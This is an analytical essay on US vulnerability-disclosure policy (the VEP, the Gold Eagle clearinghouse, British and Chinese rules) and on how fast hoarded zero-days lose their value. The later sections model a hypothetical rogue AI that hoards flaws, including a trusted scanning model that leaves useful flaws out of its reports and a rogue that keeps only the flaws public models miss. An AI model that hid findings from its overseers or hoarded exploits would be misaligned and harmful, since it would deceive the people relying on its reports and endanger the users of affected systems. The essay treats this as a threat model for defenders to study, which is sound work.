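*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) states that agencies should disclose a flaw unless they can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Rob Joyce, who oversaw the process when the White House published the policy, argued that the government needed some flaws to pursue highly capable adversaries "whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked", as the National Cryptologic Foundation (2017) recounted.

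A flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known to enter the process. "Newly discovered" means that the government learned of it after the first version of the process took effect in February 2010, whether an agency found the flaw itself, bought it, obtained it through spying or heard of it from an outsider. A flaw counts as publicly known once its vendor is aware of it, even if the public is not. The charter also excludes badly configured devices and products designed without any security.

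An agency that learns of a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. The Equities Review Board settles disagreements. Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. A White House official directs the process.

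| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The agency describes the flaw and the affected products, and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| Notification | The secretariat alerts the other agencies | One business day |
| Response | Each agency with a stake agrees or objects | Five business days |
| Discussion | The agencies that disagree look for a consensus | Seven business days |
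| Decision | The board decides, by vote if necessary | Monthly meeting, or sooner if urgent |
| Disclosure | The submitting agency, or another on its behalf, tells the vendor | Seven business days where possible |
| Review of a kept flaw | The board reconsiders it | Every year until the flaw is disclosed, public or otherwise dealt with |

The board meets only about disputed cases. The recommendation stands if every agency with a stake accepts it. An agency that loses a vote can contest the result through the National Security Council, where the dispute can go up through committees to the president.

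The board also has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. Officials can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without explaining the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, warn allied governments in secret, or inform the vendor indirectly. After a disclosure, the agency must check whether the vendor is acting urgently enough, and the government can take other steps if the vendor is not.

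### What the board weighs

An annex to the charter lists the considerations in four groups. The defensive group covers how widely people use the product, how much they depend on its security, what access an attacker needs, how much damage the flaw allows and how likely others are to find it. The operational group covers the flaw's value against important targets, whether the agency has another way to reach them, and whether disclosure would expose a secret source or method. The other two cover harm to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw became known.

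Some of the defensive questions are about patching. Officials must estimate how likely the vendor is to produce a fix, how soon owners will install it, and what share of systems will still be unpatched a year later or will never be patched. They must also judge whether enough people will install the patch to offset the harm of revealing the flaw to attackers.

Slow patching can count as a reason to keep a flaw secret. If half the affected hospital scanners will never get the update, disclosure could leave that half worse off. This reasoning holds only while nobody else finds the flaw. An attacker who finds it independently can use it against every scanner, including those the hospitals would have patched after disclosure.

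The charter assigns no weights to these considerations, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions on the same flaw.

### One flaw through the process

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the faulty line in the invented image library on Monday 2 March 2026, before anyone has reported it. The agency wants to watch a foreign intelligence officer whose phone uses the library. The NSA submits the flaw that day and recommends keeping it.

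The secretariat tells the other agencies on Tuesday. By 10 March, Homeland Security has objected because hospital scanners contain the same library, and Commerce has objected on behalf of phone makers. The FBI supports the NSA and hopes to use the flaw in a criminal case. The agencies meet but still disagree on 19 March, so the case goes to the board's next monthly meeting, on 1 April.

At the meeting, the NSA says it has no other way into the officer's phone. Homeland Security replies that the flaw is 14 years old and easy to spot with an AI model. Most members vote to disclose, and the NSA tells the volunteer maintainer by 10 April. Although every official meets the deadline, 39 days pass before the maintainer hears about the flaw and work on a patch can begin.

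If the vote had been to keep the flaw secret, the NSA could have used it until the review in April 2027. A diligent board would ask for evidence sooner if it learned that criminals were attacking scanners, but the scanners' owners would not know they were at risk.

### Exceptions

Some flaws never reach the board because of the terms on which the government got them. A company that sells an exploit may require a non-disclosure agreement, and a foreign intelligence service may share a flaw on condition that the United States keep it secret. The charter also exempts certain sensitive operations, in categories described in a classified annex. Agencies keep their own lists of these flaws and report them to the board's chair, while the other members are told only how many there are.

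A purchase can keep a flaw out of review. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau later said it had not bought the rights to the technical details, so it did not know enough about the flaw to submit it. An agency could give the same explanation if it paid for an AI service that broke into devices without revealing how.

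One practical reason for the exception is that sellers and allies might stop supplying flaws if the board could disclose them, which would leave vendors no better informed than before. But the exception rewards agencies for accepting secrecy terms they might have been able to refuse. A rule against buying flaws on such terms would remove that incentive, though agencies would lose some purchases.

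### The public figures

In 2015 the NSA said that it had released more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made and used in the United States. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had sued to obtain the VEP's documents, suggested attaching "an asterisk or four" to the claim. The percentage omits any flaw that skipped the review and doesn't show when the others were released. Current and former officials told Reuters, in a report carried by The Japan Times (2015), that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. The 91% could therefore include flaws that the agency had already exploited.

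Jason Healey, a researcher then at Columbia University, tried to estimate the size of the government's stockpile from interviews, budgets and public documents. At a conference in August 2016 he asked the audience to guess the number, and most guessed hundreds. Healey's own estimate was dozens, and he said the result had shocked him (Fortune, 2016). If he was right, the NSA relied on a small set of valuable flaws. Even one such flaw could do great damage, as EternalBlue showed.

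A law passed in December 2019 requires the intelligence agencies to report figures on the process to Congress each year, a few of them unclassified. According to the unclassified report on 2023, which Senator Ron Wyden released in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public. Agencies had submitted 29 of those flaws that year and the other 10 in earlier years, when the government considered them but did not disclose them.

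The report did not give the number of flaws the board kept in 2023 or the total it held. It also omitted how long agencies had held the 39 disclosed flaws and whether they had used them. Without the number kept in 2023, readers cannot calculate the disclosure rate. The 39 disclosures would be most of 45 submissions but less than a tenth of 400.

In 2020 the NSA publicly took credit for warning Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw, and security professionals praised the change in culture. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* was more critical. A publicised disclosure helps the product's users, but it does not show which other flaws an agency has kept.

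### Whom the process binds

The VEP applies to federal agencies and to contractors working for them. It does not cover a private company's own research, so when Anthropic or OpenAI finds a zero-day that way, the company, rather than the board, decides what to do with it. The company follows its own disclosure policy, which usually includes a deadline for publication. The VEP would apply if the government bought the flaw, received it from the company or found it independently, provided that the vendor did not yet know of it.

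The most serious AI-found flaws to become public so far in 2026 were in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, and could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Researchers using AI models, including OpenAI's, reported them privately to PHP's maintainers in August, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. The maintainers spent two months on a fix with OpenAI and outside researchers. The NSA's public role was to advise organisations, on 21 October, to take their websites offline if they could not repair them at once. Amazon had seen someone trying to exploit the flaws four days before they became public.

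The PHP case also shows a gap in the charter's definitions. The maintainers knew of the flaws from August, so the flaws counted as publicly known under the charter, although almost nobody had heard of them. An American agency that learned of them in September could have used them for a month without asking the board. There is no public evidence that any agency did. The gap mattered little in 2017 because few reported flaws took long to fix, but thousands are now waiting for patches.

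The charter is also only a policy, so a president can rewrite it without asking Congress. Congress has required reports on the process but has never required agencies to disclose a flaw.

### When flaws arrive by the thousand

By May 2026, outside reviewers had confirmed about 1,590 of the serious findings in open-source software from Anthropic's use of one model, Mythos Preview. That is roughly 40 times the number of flaws the government disclosed through the VEP in 2023.

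The process in its present form could not handle that many flaws. If agencies submitted 5,000 a year and disagreed about one in ten, the board would have about 42 disputes to settle at each monthly meeting. At half an hour each, a meeting would last 21 hours. Every flaw the board kept would return for review a year later.

The agencies might avoid the long meetings by objecting less often, but that would be worse. To object, an agency needs a specialist who can work out within five business days which power plants or banks use the affected software. CISA, the part of Homeland Security best placed to do this, has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). If nobody has time to object, the submitting agency's recommendation stands, so a very large number of submissions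 from the NSA would in effect let the NSA decide alone again, as its director did before 2010.

*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026), published in September, argues that the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will soon find so many of them, and it discusses moving beyond the VEP. The agreement between Healey and Daniel carries some weight, since Daniel ran the process under President Obama and Healey spent years studying it from outside.

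The main argument for keeping fewer flaws is that somebody else may find them. Suppose that keeping a certain flaw for a year is worth $50 million to the government, and that an attacker who found it in that time would do $500 million of damage. If the chance of such an attack is 5%, the expected damage is $25 million, so keeping the flaw is the better choice. If the chance is 20%, the expected damage is $100 million, and disclosure is better. The lower figure was often plausible when finding a flaw took a rare expert several months, but it is much less plausible for a flaw that a model can find in an afternoon, because other people can run similar models.

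AI also makes individual flaws easier to replace, so an agency loses less by disclosing one. This argument weakens if patching succeeds. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, describes a future in which faster discovery leaves governments with fewer exploits. Agencies would then value the remaining exploits more and fight harder to keep them.

One reform would make disclosure automatic for any flaw an agency found with a widely available model, unless the agency asked for an exemption and the board agreed within a few days. The board would then spend its time on the few flaws that agencies strongly wanted to keep. A second reform would put an expiry date on each decision to keep a flaw, perhaps 90 days, after which the agency would have to disclose the flaw or win a new vote to keep it. The board now reviews each kept flaw only once a year, although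 AI models improve every few months.

Intelligence officials could object that automatic disclosure would disarm the United States while its rivals kept their flaws. Any disclosure carries this risk, but a rival may be relying on the same flaw, and a patch would then take it away from both sides. Officials could also object that a burst of disclosures would reveal which products the NSA studies. The government could hide much of this by reporting flaws through an intermediary. A more practical objection is that maintainers already have more reports than they can handle and would not patch every flaw in another few thousand from the government. The government could reduce that problem by sending a tested patch with each report and paying for the maintainer's time.

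Daniel thinks sorting vulnerabilities matters as much as disclosing them. In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), an interview from October, he said that attackers have historically exploited only 5% or 6% of vulnerabilities, and that many AI findings are either false or concern software that is never connected to the internet. He also quoted Joyce's description of the period as "the great cleansing forest fire of old software". Daniel and Joyce, who both once oversaw decisions to keep flaws, now expect AI to clear out many of the old ones.

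### Reports that the NSA uses Mythos

The NSA also has access to the kind of AI that is finding flaws in such large numbers. In April 2026, two sources told Axios that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though its parent department, the Defense Department, was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and trying to cut the company off. It was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems for weaknesses. In June, Semafor relayed a report that the NSA was using the model for hacking.

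Neither report establishes that the NSA has found new flaws with Mythos and kept them. "Hacking" might mean writing exploits for known flaws, or planning how to move through a network after a break-in. It would still be surprising if an agency that attacks foreign computers used one of the best flaw-finding models only for defence. Before Mythos Preview came out, Uren (2026) argued in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and Cyber Command needed models from every American AI company, because nobody could predict which firm would lead next.

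Any zero-day that the NSA finds with Mythos should enter the VEP like one that an analyst finds by hand, because the charter contains no exception for AI. Anthropic's partners have been searching much of the same code with the same model and reporting what they find, so the NSA should expect ordinary patches to fix many of the flaws it finds with Mythos. It could respond by disclosing them early, or by using them quickly while they still work. Using them quickly would get more intelligence out of each flaw, but each use also gives the target a chance to notice the exploit and copy it.

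The NSA also has its own computers to protect. In November, one of its internal communications systems failed while staff were patching a flaw found with heavy AI assistance, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said in a television interview reported by Mother Jones.

### Gold Eagle

The government has built a separate channel for flaws that private AI systems find. In June 2026, *The AI arms race everyone’s ignoring*, a commentary from the security firm Xint published by Federal News Network, complained that the United States had the best discovery tools but no policy for handling the results. It described the existing disclosure system as "designed for a world where humans found one bug at a time". Xint sells AI-based security testing, so it benefits when people take the problem seriously, but its description of the system was fair.

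Executive Order 14409, issued that month, told the Treasury to lead the creation of a clearinghouse for AI-discovered flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) jointly run the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle. The law firm Wiley described how it works in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). AI developers and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily submit the flaws they find. Gold Eagle checks whether each flaw is real, merges duplicate reports and ranks the flaws by urgency. It then passes them to vendors through VINCE, an existing reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Gold Eagle is also meant to keep organisations from wasting effort by scanning the same code.

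The US government uses the VEP to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw at all. Gold Eagle is meant to get information about flaws to vendors efficiently, on the assumption that they should have it. Companies can still report flaws directly to maintainers, and existing disclosure programmes continue.

*Policy Pulse* criticised the order in June, arguing that it covered how to measure AI models' abilities but left the large number of resulting reports to programmes built for human researchers. It also warned that a federal clearinghouse might compete with established disclosure practices instead of supporting them. Wiley's account suggests that the government avoided the worst of that competition by using VINCE and leaving other channels open.

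Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts also called the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That modest aim is probably the right one. Gold Eagle can help a vendor choose which ten reports out of a thousand to read today, but someone still has to write the patches.

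Jay Gazlay, a CISA official responsible for vulnerability management, said in October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the submissions first. He said most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, and urged agencies to focus on systems exposed to the internet and on flaws that attackers are known to use. This advice is sensible for a team with too little time, but it is riskier against a rogue AI, which could search the ignored flaws for combinations that are serious. Gazlay said his team had used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an attacker run code remotely.

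Companies also have reason to be cautious, because sharing a flaw can expose them to lawsuits or regulators. The main federal law that protects such sharing was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley advised participants to look for protection in their contracts as well.

They may also wonder who else will see their reports. The NSA belongs to one of the three departments that run Gold Eagle, and it would value a collection of confirmed, unpatched flaws. CISA faced a similar worry in 2020, when it ordered federal agencies to accept reports of flaws in their own systems. It promised not to send the VEP any flaws it received under that order. A public promise that no agency will exploit a flaw submitted to Gold Eagle would give companies a reason to trust it, and the NSA would lose little if vendors are about to patch those flaws anyway.

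### Britain and China

Britain published its own process in 2018. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, runs it with the National Cyber Security Centre, its defensive arm. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first, and harder cases go to a more senior board and then to a committee chaired by the centre's chief executive. The default is disclosure, and officials review a kept flaw at least once a year. Fewer people have to agree than in Washington, which should make decisions faster, but no department outside the intelligence world has a regular vote. A judicial commissioner's office provides outside oversight. The process has exceptions, including flaws in software that its maker no longer supports, since there is nobody to write a patch.

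China obtains flaws differently. Since September 2021, it has required companies that supply network hardware or software there to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Few vendors can write and distribute a patch that quickly. The rule also bars researchers from publishing details before a fix without official approval, and from sending unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

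In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including some connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft had suggested a year earlier that the rule probably helped explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing fits, but the hackers were also becoming more skilled, so the rule's effect is uncertain. Chinese officials present the rule as a way to get flaws fixed, and a ministry that hears about flaws early can press vendors to fix them.

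The authorities have enforced the rule's intent even where its wording was less clear. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used open-source logging tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the government about the flaw.

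The American process covers flaws that the government's own agencies obtain, while China's rule gives the state early notice of flaws that anyone reports to a covered vendor. China's rule makes lawful disclosure riskier when AI does it at scale. If an American company reports 500 zero-days to a manufacturer that sells in China, the manufacturer may have to pass all 500 to the ministry two days later, months before the last patch is ready. The finder can shorten the time that the ministry knows about unpatched flaws by sending a tested patch with each report, or by spacing the reports so that the manufacturer never has more open flaws than it can fix.

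## How long a secret flaw stays useful to whoever hoards it

Hoarded flaws become useless over time as other people find them and maintainers fix them. The rediscovery rate is the share of secretly held flaws that someone else finds independently in a given period. If the rate is low, most of a hoard built today will work for years, and a rogue AI can wait for a good moment to attack. If the rate is high, the AI has to use its flaws quickly or keep finding replacements. The best-known estimates date from 2017, when people did nearly all the searching.

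### Inside a real hoard

Owners of secret flaws rarely let outsiders study them, but Ablon and Bogart, of the US research institute RAND, got access to one collection for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They examined records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which came from a private group they called BUSBY. They believed the collection resembled what a capable state might hold.

| What had happened to the flaw by March 2016 | Share of the 207 exploits |
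|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that its maker maintained | 31.9% |
| Still secret, in software that nobody maintained | 6.3% |
| An outsider found it, and a patch or security notice followed | 33.3% |
| An outsider discussed it in public, but no security notice followed | 2.9% |
| BUSBY published it | 3.9% |
| Programmers rewrote the code and removed it without knowing | 10.1% |
| Unknown | 11.6% |

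Flaws in abandoned software are the safest to hoard because no one will patch them. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code, and fewer because another researcher found the flaw. In BUSBY's records, however, outsiders had found 36% of the flaws, while code rewrites had removed 10%.

Code changes can also make a flaw exploitable, which gives a hoarder a reason to keep flaws that look useless today. BUSBY once found a flaw that it could not exploit in the 32-bit version of a system. The flaw became exploitable in the 64-bit version, and more than five years passed before a patch came out.

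To estimate the rediscovery rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks the collection at regular intervals and throws out every flaw that outsiders have disclosed. The owner would lose a median of 5.76% of the collection at each yearly check, or 0.87% at each check if they were 90 days apart. Over the 14 years, about 40% of the collection became public, including the few flaws that BUSBY published itself.

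Ablon and Bogart also estimated how long a flaw lasted after BUSBY found it. Many flaws were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart therefore applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, to 127 exploits with known dates. The average life was 6.9 years and the median was 5.07 years. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

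The two sets of results do not agree well. At a loss of 5.76% a year, half the flaws would last nearly 12 years, while a median life of five years implies a loss of about 12.8% a year. This is probably partly because the yearly losses varied a lot (their standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points), and the median yearly loss gives no extra weight to the worst years. The survival estimate also left out flaws in abandoned software and flaws of unknown status. People usually quote the 5.7% figure, but a hoarder who relied on it would probably lose flaws faster than expected.

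Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average shelf life at about one year, with a range of one month to three years, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. BUSBY had bought nine exploits from outside researchers, and the seven whose flaws became public lasted about 1.4 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautioned that the RAND dataset was small and possibly unusual.

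### Counting duplicate reports

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris gathered 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, from public and company records rather than a secret collection. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second, independent party had also reported it.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
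| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In an earlier, July 2017 version of the study, Herr and colleagues put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. They lowered it after checking the Chrome records by hand and finding that some of the supposed duplicates were repeat reports from one person or from Google's automatic testing system.

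The corrected rates may still be too low. Hardly anyone reports a flaw that already has a patch, so the records mostly include second finders who reported it before the patch. Other people would have longer to find a flaw that stayed secret for a full year. Poor record-keeping also hides some cases. Two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

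Less severe flaws seem more likely to be found by more than one person. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported to it had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. The flaws a hoarder most wants may therefore stay useful for longer than average.

### Why the estimates differ

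The two studies cover different kinds of flaws. BUSBY's researchers picked flaws for secret use and may have searched in ways most people did not. Herr and colleagues' sample includes many flaws that ordinary testing tools could find. A rogue AI's hoard would presumably look more like BUSBY's, because there is little point in keeping a flaw that someone else is about to report.

The studies also count different events. RAND recorded a rediscovery only when the flaw became public. Jason Healey, who had estimated the size of the US government's stockpile, objected in The Intercept (2017) that this misses the cases critics of stockpiles worry about, in which another state or a criminal gang finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Healey was right that RAND's figures understate the danger to the public. But the first hoarder can still use the flaw while the second keeps it secret, so RAND's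 narrower count is the better guide to how long a flaw keeps working.

### How fast a hoard shrinks

If each flaw has the same yearly chance *r* of being found and fixed, a hoard of N₀ flaws shrinks to N₀ × (1 − *r*)ᵗ after *t* years. Its half-life, the time until half the flaws are gone, is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *r*).

| Yearly loss | Half-life | Left of 100 after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
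|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's median) | 11.8 years | 94 | 75 | 56 |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues' overall rate) | 5.1 years | 87 | 51 | 26 |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 80 | 33 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 year | 50 | 3 | Probably none |

Treating Herr and colleagues' 12.7% as a yearly loss gives almost exactly the median life that RAND found in its survival analysis. The match is partly luck, since the studies measured different things, but it suggests that they disagree less than their headline figures imply.

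Some flaws are more likely to be found than others. Suppose that half of a 100-flaw hoard is easy to find and shrinks by 50% a year, while the other half is hard to find and shrinks by 5%. The hoard loses 27 or 28 flaws in the first year. After five years, about 40 flaws are left, nearly all of them hard to find. If the whole hoard had kept shrinking at its first-year rate, only 20 would be left. A quick early decline therefore doesn't mean that a hoard will soon be empty.

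### Whether flaws run out

How much patching hurts a hoarder in the long run depends on how many flaws the software contains. The security researcher Dan Geer framed this as whether flaws are sparse or dense. If they are dense, a hoarder who loses one can soon find another. If they are sparse, each patch removes a noticeable share of them, and people searching the same code will keep finding the same ones. Geer argued in 2014 that flaws were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market, while Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful.

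In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla used a public catalogue of flaws to test whether searching depletes the supply. If it does, people should find fewer flaws each quarter as a version ages. None of the four systems he followed, which included Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, showed a statistically clear decline. When he grouped flaws by the year programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group declined clearly. He could not rule out that years of finding and fixing had made no difference to the supply. But each system had only 39 to 111 recorded flaws, so the test could easily have missed a modest decline.

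Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion about disclosure. Publishing a flaw leads to attacks on machines that nobody has patched, so a well-meaning finder may do less harm by staying silent. In his model, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would later find the flaw independently, C_private is the harm from secret attacks before the flaw becomes public, and C_public is the harm from attacks afterwards. If C_private is $10 million and C_public is $40 million, disclosure is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds 80%. If flaws are dense, *p* would rarely be that high.

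The argument assumes that no attacker has the flaw yet. If a rogue AI already has it, *p* is 1, and disclosure is better whenever secret attacks would do any harm. Rescorla's case for silence is therefore weakest against an opponent likely to have found the flaw first.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found better evidence of depletion in 2006. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, whose developers audit their code unusually carefully. Reports of flaws present in the code from the start became less frequent, but slowly, since the median lifetime of such flaws was at least 2.6 years. In his doctoral thesis, Ozment also described strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently found the same flaws.

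The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw described earlier was already in the code when Ozment and Schechter published, and Mythos Preview found it twenty years later. A falling rate of discovery can simply mean that people are running out of flaws they can find with their current tools. Lbath and colleagues also found that, across widely used software, reports of severe flaws that had survived for a decade or more were several times as frequent in 2026 as before.

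New code adds new flaws. Axelrod and Iliev noted in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014) that researchers had found more than 400 serious problems in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome between 2009 and 2012, and that each new version introduced more. If each year developers add *k* flaws and defenders remove a share *r* of the total, the number of flaws settles at *k* ÷ *r*. With 40 new flaws a year, it settles at 200 if defenders remove 20% and at 80 if they remove half. Scanning code before release, as Buterin proposed, would reduce *k*.

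A hoarder benefits from new flaws only if it keeps searching. A rogue AI that copied a list of flaws but lost access to large amounts of computing power would have fewer usable flaws over time.

### One survivor out of a hundred

Suppose a rogue AI holds 100 secret flaws, and defenders start scanning and patching all the affected software. They remove each flaw with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. A flaw counts as removed only once the patch has reached the machines the AI is targeting. The chance that at least one flaw survives is 1 − *p*¹⁰⁰.

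| Chance of removing each flaw | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that at least one of 100 survives | Chance that at least one of 1,000 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | About 1% | About 10% |

The rogue would almost certainly still have a working flaw even if defenders removed 95% of its hoard. To reduce the chance that any flaw survives to about 1%, defenders could miss only one flaw in 10,000. Making the hoard ten times larger would cancel out a tenfold reduction in the share that defenders miss.

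Defenders often find related flaws together, because programmers copy the same mistake into several programs and a scan that detects one copy tends to detect the others. Suppose that the 100 flaws fall into ten families of ten, and that defenders have a 95% chance of removing each whole family. The chance that at least one flaw survives is then 40%, compared with 99.4% if defenders found each flaw independently. If they have a 95% chance of finding all 100 flaws together and otherwise find none, it is 5%.

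On average, five flaws survive in all these cases. When finds are correlated, defenders clear the whole hoard more often, but when they fail, the rogue is left with many working flaws at once. A blind spot shared by all the defenders' tools could have this effect.

### Why one flaw may be too few

A serious attack often needs several flaws. Stuxnet, a worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero-days, as Axelrod and Iliev recount. These flaws let it load itself from a flash drive, spread between machines that shared a printer, and take full control of each machine. A modern web browser runs risky code in a sealed compartment, so an attacker may need one flaw to run a program there and another to get out.

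Suppose an attack requires four kinds of flaw and the rogue holds 25 of each. If defenders have a 95% chance of removing each flaw, the rogue has a 27% chance of keeping at least one of every kind. If the defenders' chance rises to 99%, the rogue's falls to about one in 400, and at 99.9% it falls to about one in 2.7 million. Each improvement helps defenders much more than it did in the earlier calculation, because the rogue now needs a flaw of all four kinds to survive.

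These odds are probably too favourable to defenders. An attacker who lacks one flaw can instead use a stolen password, trick an employee or exploit an n-day on an unpatched machine. Some targets are also badly protected. One surviving flaw might be enough to shut down a small water plant, even if it would not get the attacker into a well-run bank.

### More finders, more duplicates

AI appears to be making rediscovery more common. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complained that duplicate reports had made the project's security mailing list almost impossible to manage. Different people were finding the same flaws with the same tools. He told anyone who had found a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

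In April Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop complete purchases without paying. The shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Someone who sorts such reports told Anand that once one person finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports follow within days. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw and kept quiet. A hoarder would have got little use from it, since a new report reached the shop about every four days.

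Independent discovery can also break an embargo, an agreement among those who know of a flaw to keep it secret until a set date. In spring 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag and agreed with the companies and projects that distribute Linux to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed within 24 hours that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

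Dirty Frag may not have been discovered entirely independently. A week earlier, researchers at Xint had published Copy Fail, another serious Linux flaw, which they found with a one-hour AI scan. The publicity could have prompted many people to look for similar flaws at once. Herr and colleagues raised the same difficulty in 2017, when a run of published flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner showed other researchers where to look. Whether a rival had a hint makes no difference to a hoarder, and any published flaw can endanger the similar ones it still holds.

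Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which announced shorter disclosure deadlines, reported, without giving figures, that rediscovery was becoming more common in the company's own work as models improved. The company said that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

None of these accounts provides a rate. Torvalds and Anand described only the duplicates that came to their attention, and a flaw that eleven people found was probably easy to find. Nobody has published a RAND-style study of a hoard built in 2026. If the yearly loss rose from 12.7% to 50%, a hoard's half-life would fall from about five years to one, but we can't yet tell from the evidence whether the loss is closer to 25%, 50% or 80%. The evidence does show that the old estimates are no longer safe to rely on for flaws that a widely available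 model can find.

### Whether a rogue model finds the same flaws

Duplicate reports tend to come from people who use similar tools. A rogue AI might search differently, and how much its discoveries overlap with the defenders' depends on how similar it is to their models.

If the rogue is a copy of a model that defenders also use, both sides can find the same flaws, and the amount of searching matters most. If each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a particular flaw, a searcher has a 63% chance of finding it in 1,000 runs and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so 5,000 runs at the same rate would cost defenders under $100,000. Defenders with more computers than a rogue copy of their own model can therefore find most of the flaws it has hoarded, much as Christiano's argument suggests.

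Running the defenders' model more times does not help if the rogue can detect mistakes that the defenders' model never would. Ablon and Bogart offered a similar explanation for the low overlap in their data. Private exploit developers may look for different flaws than the people who report flaws do, and manual study of code often finds different flaws than automatic testing does.

A rogue could also run publicly available models on the same code and hoard only the flaws they missed. Defenders' tools would already have failed to find each of these flaws once, so a removal rate of 95% would be far too optimistic. The rogue would have to repeat the test whenever defenders got a better model, which might find flaws the earlier models had missed.

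The danger is greater if the rogue model is the defenders' own scanner. A model that a company trusts to search its code could leave a few useful flaws out of its reports, and staff who relied on that model alone might never notice. Searching the same code with another developer's model gives some protection. Since open-weight models have quickly followed closed ones, defenders can check a closed model's results against an open-weight model's without waiting long.

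Comparing two models' findings also helps to estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one model finds 80 flaws, another finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The second model found half of the first model's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws in the code, the total is 120. The two lists together contain 100, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If there are flaws that neither model can detect, the estimate is too low because it leaves them out.

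### When to use a secret flaw

A hoarder who expects to lose a flaw has to choose between using it now and waiting for a better occasion. Axelrod and Iliev modeled this choice mathematically. In their model, Persistence (*P*) is the probability that an unused flaw will still work next year, and Stealth (*S*) is the probability that a flaw will still work next year if its holder uses it now. Faster discovery and patching lower Persistence.

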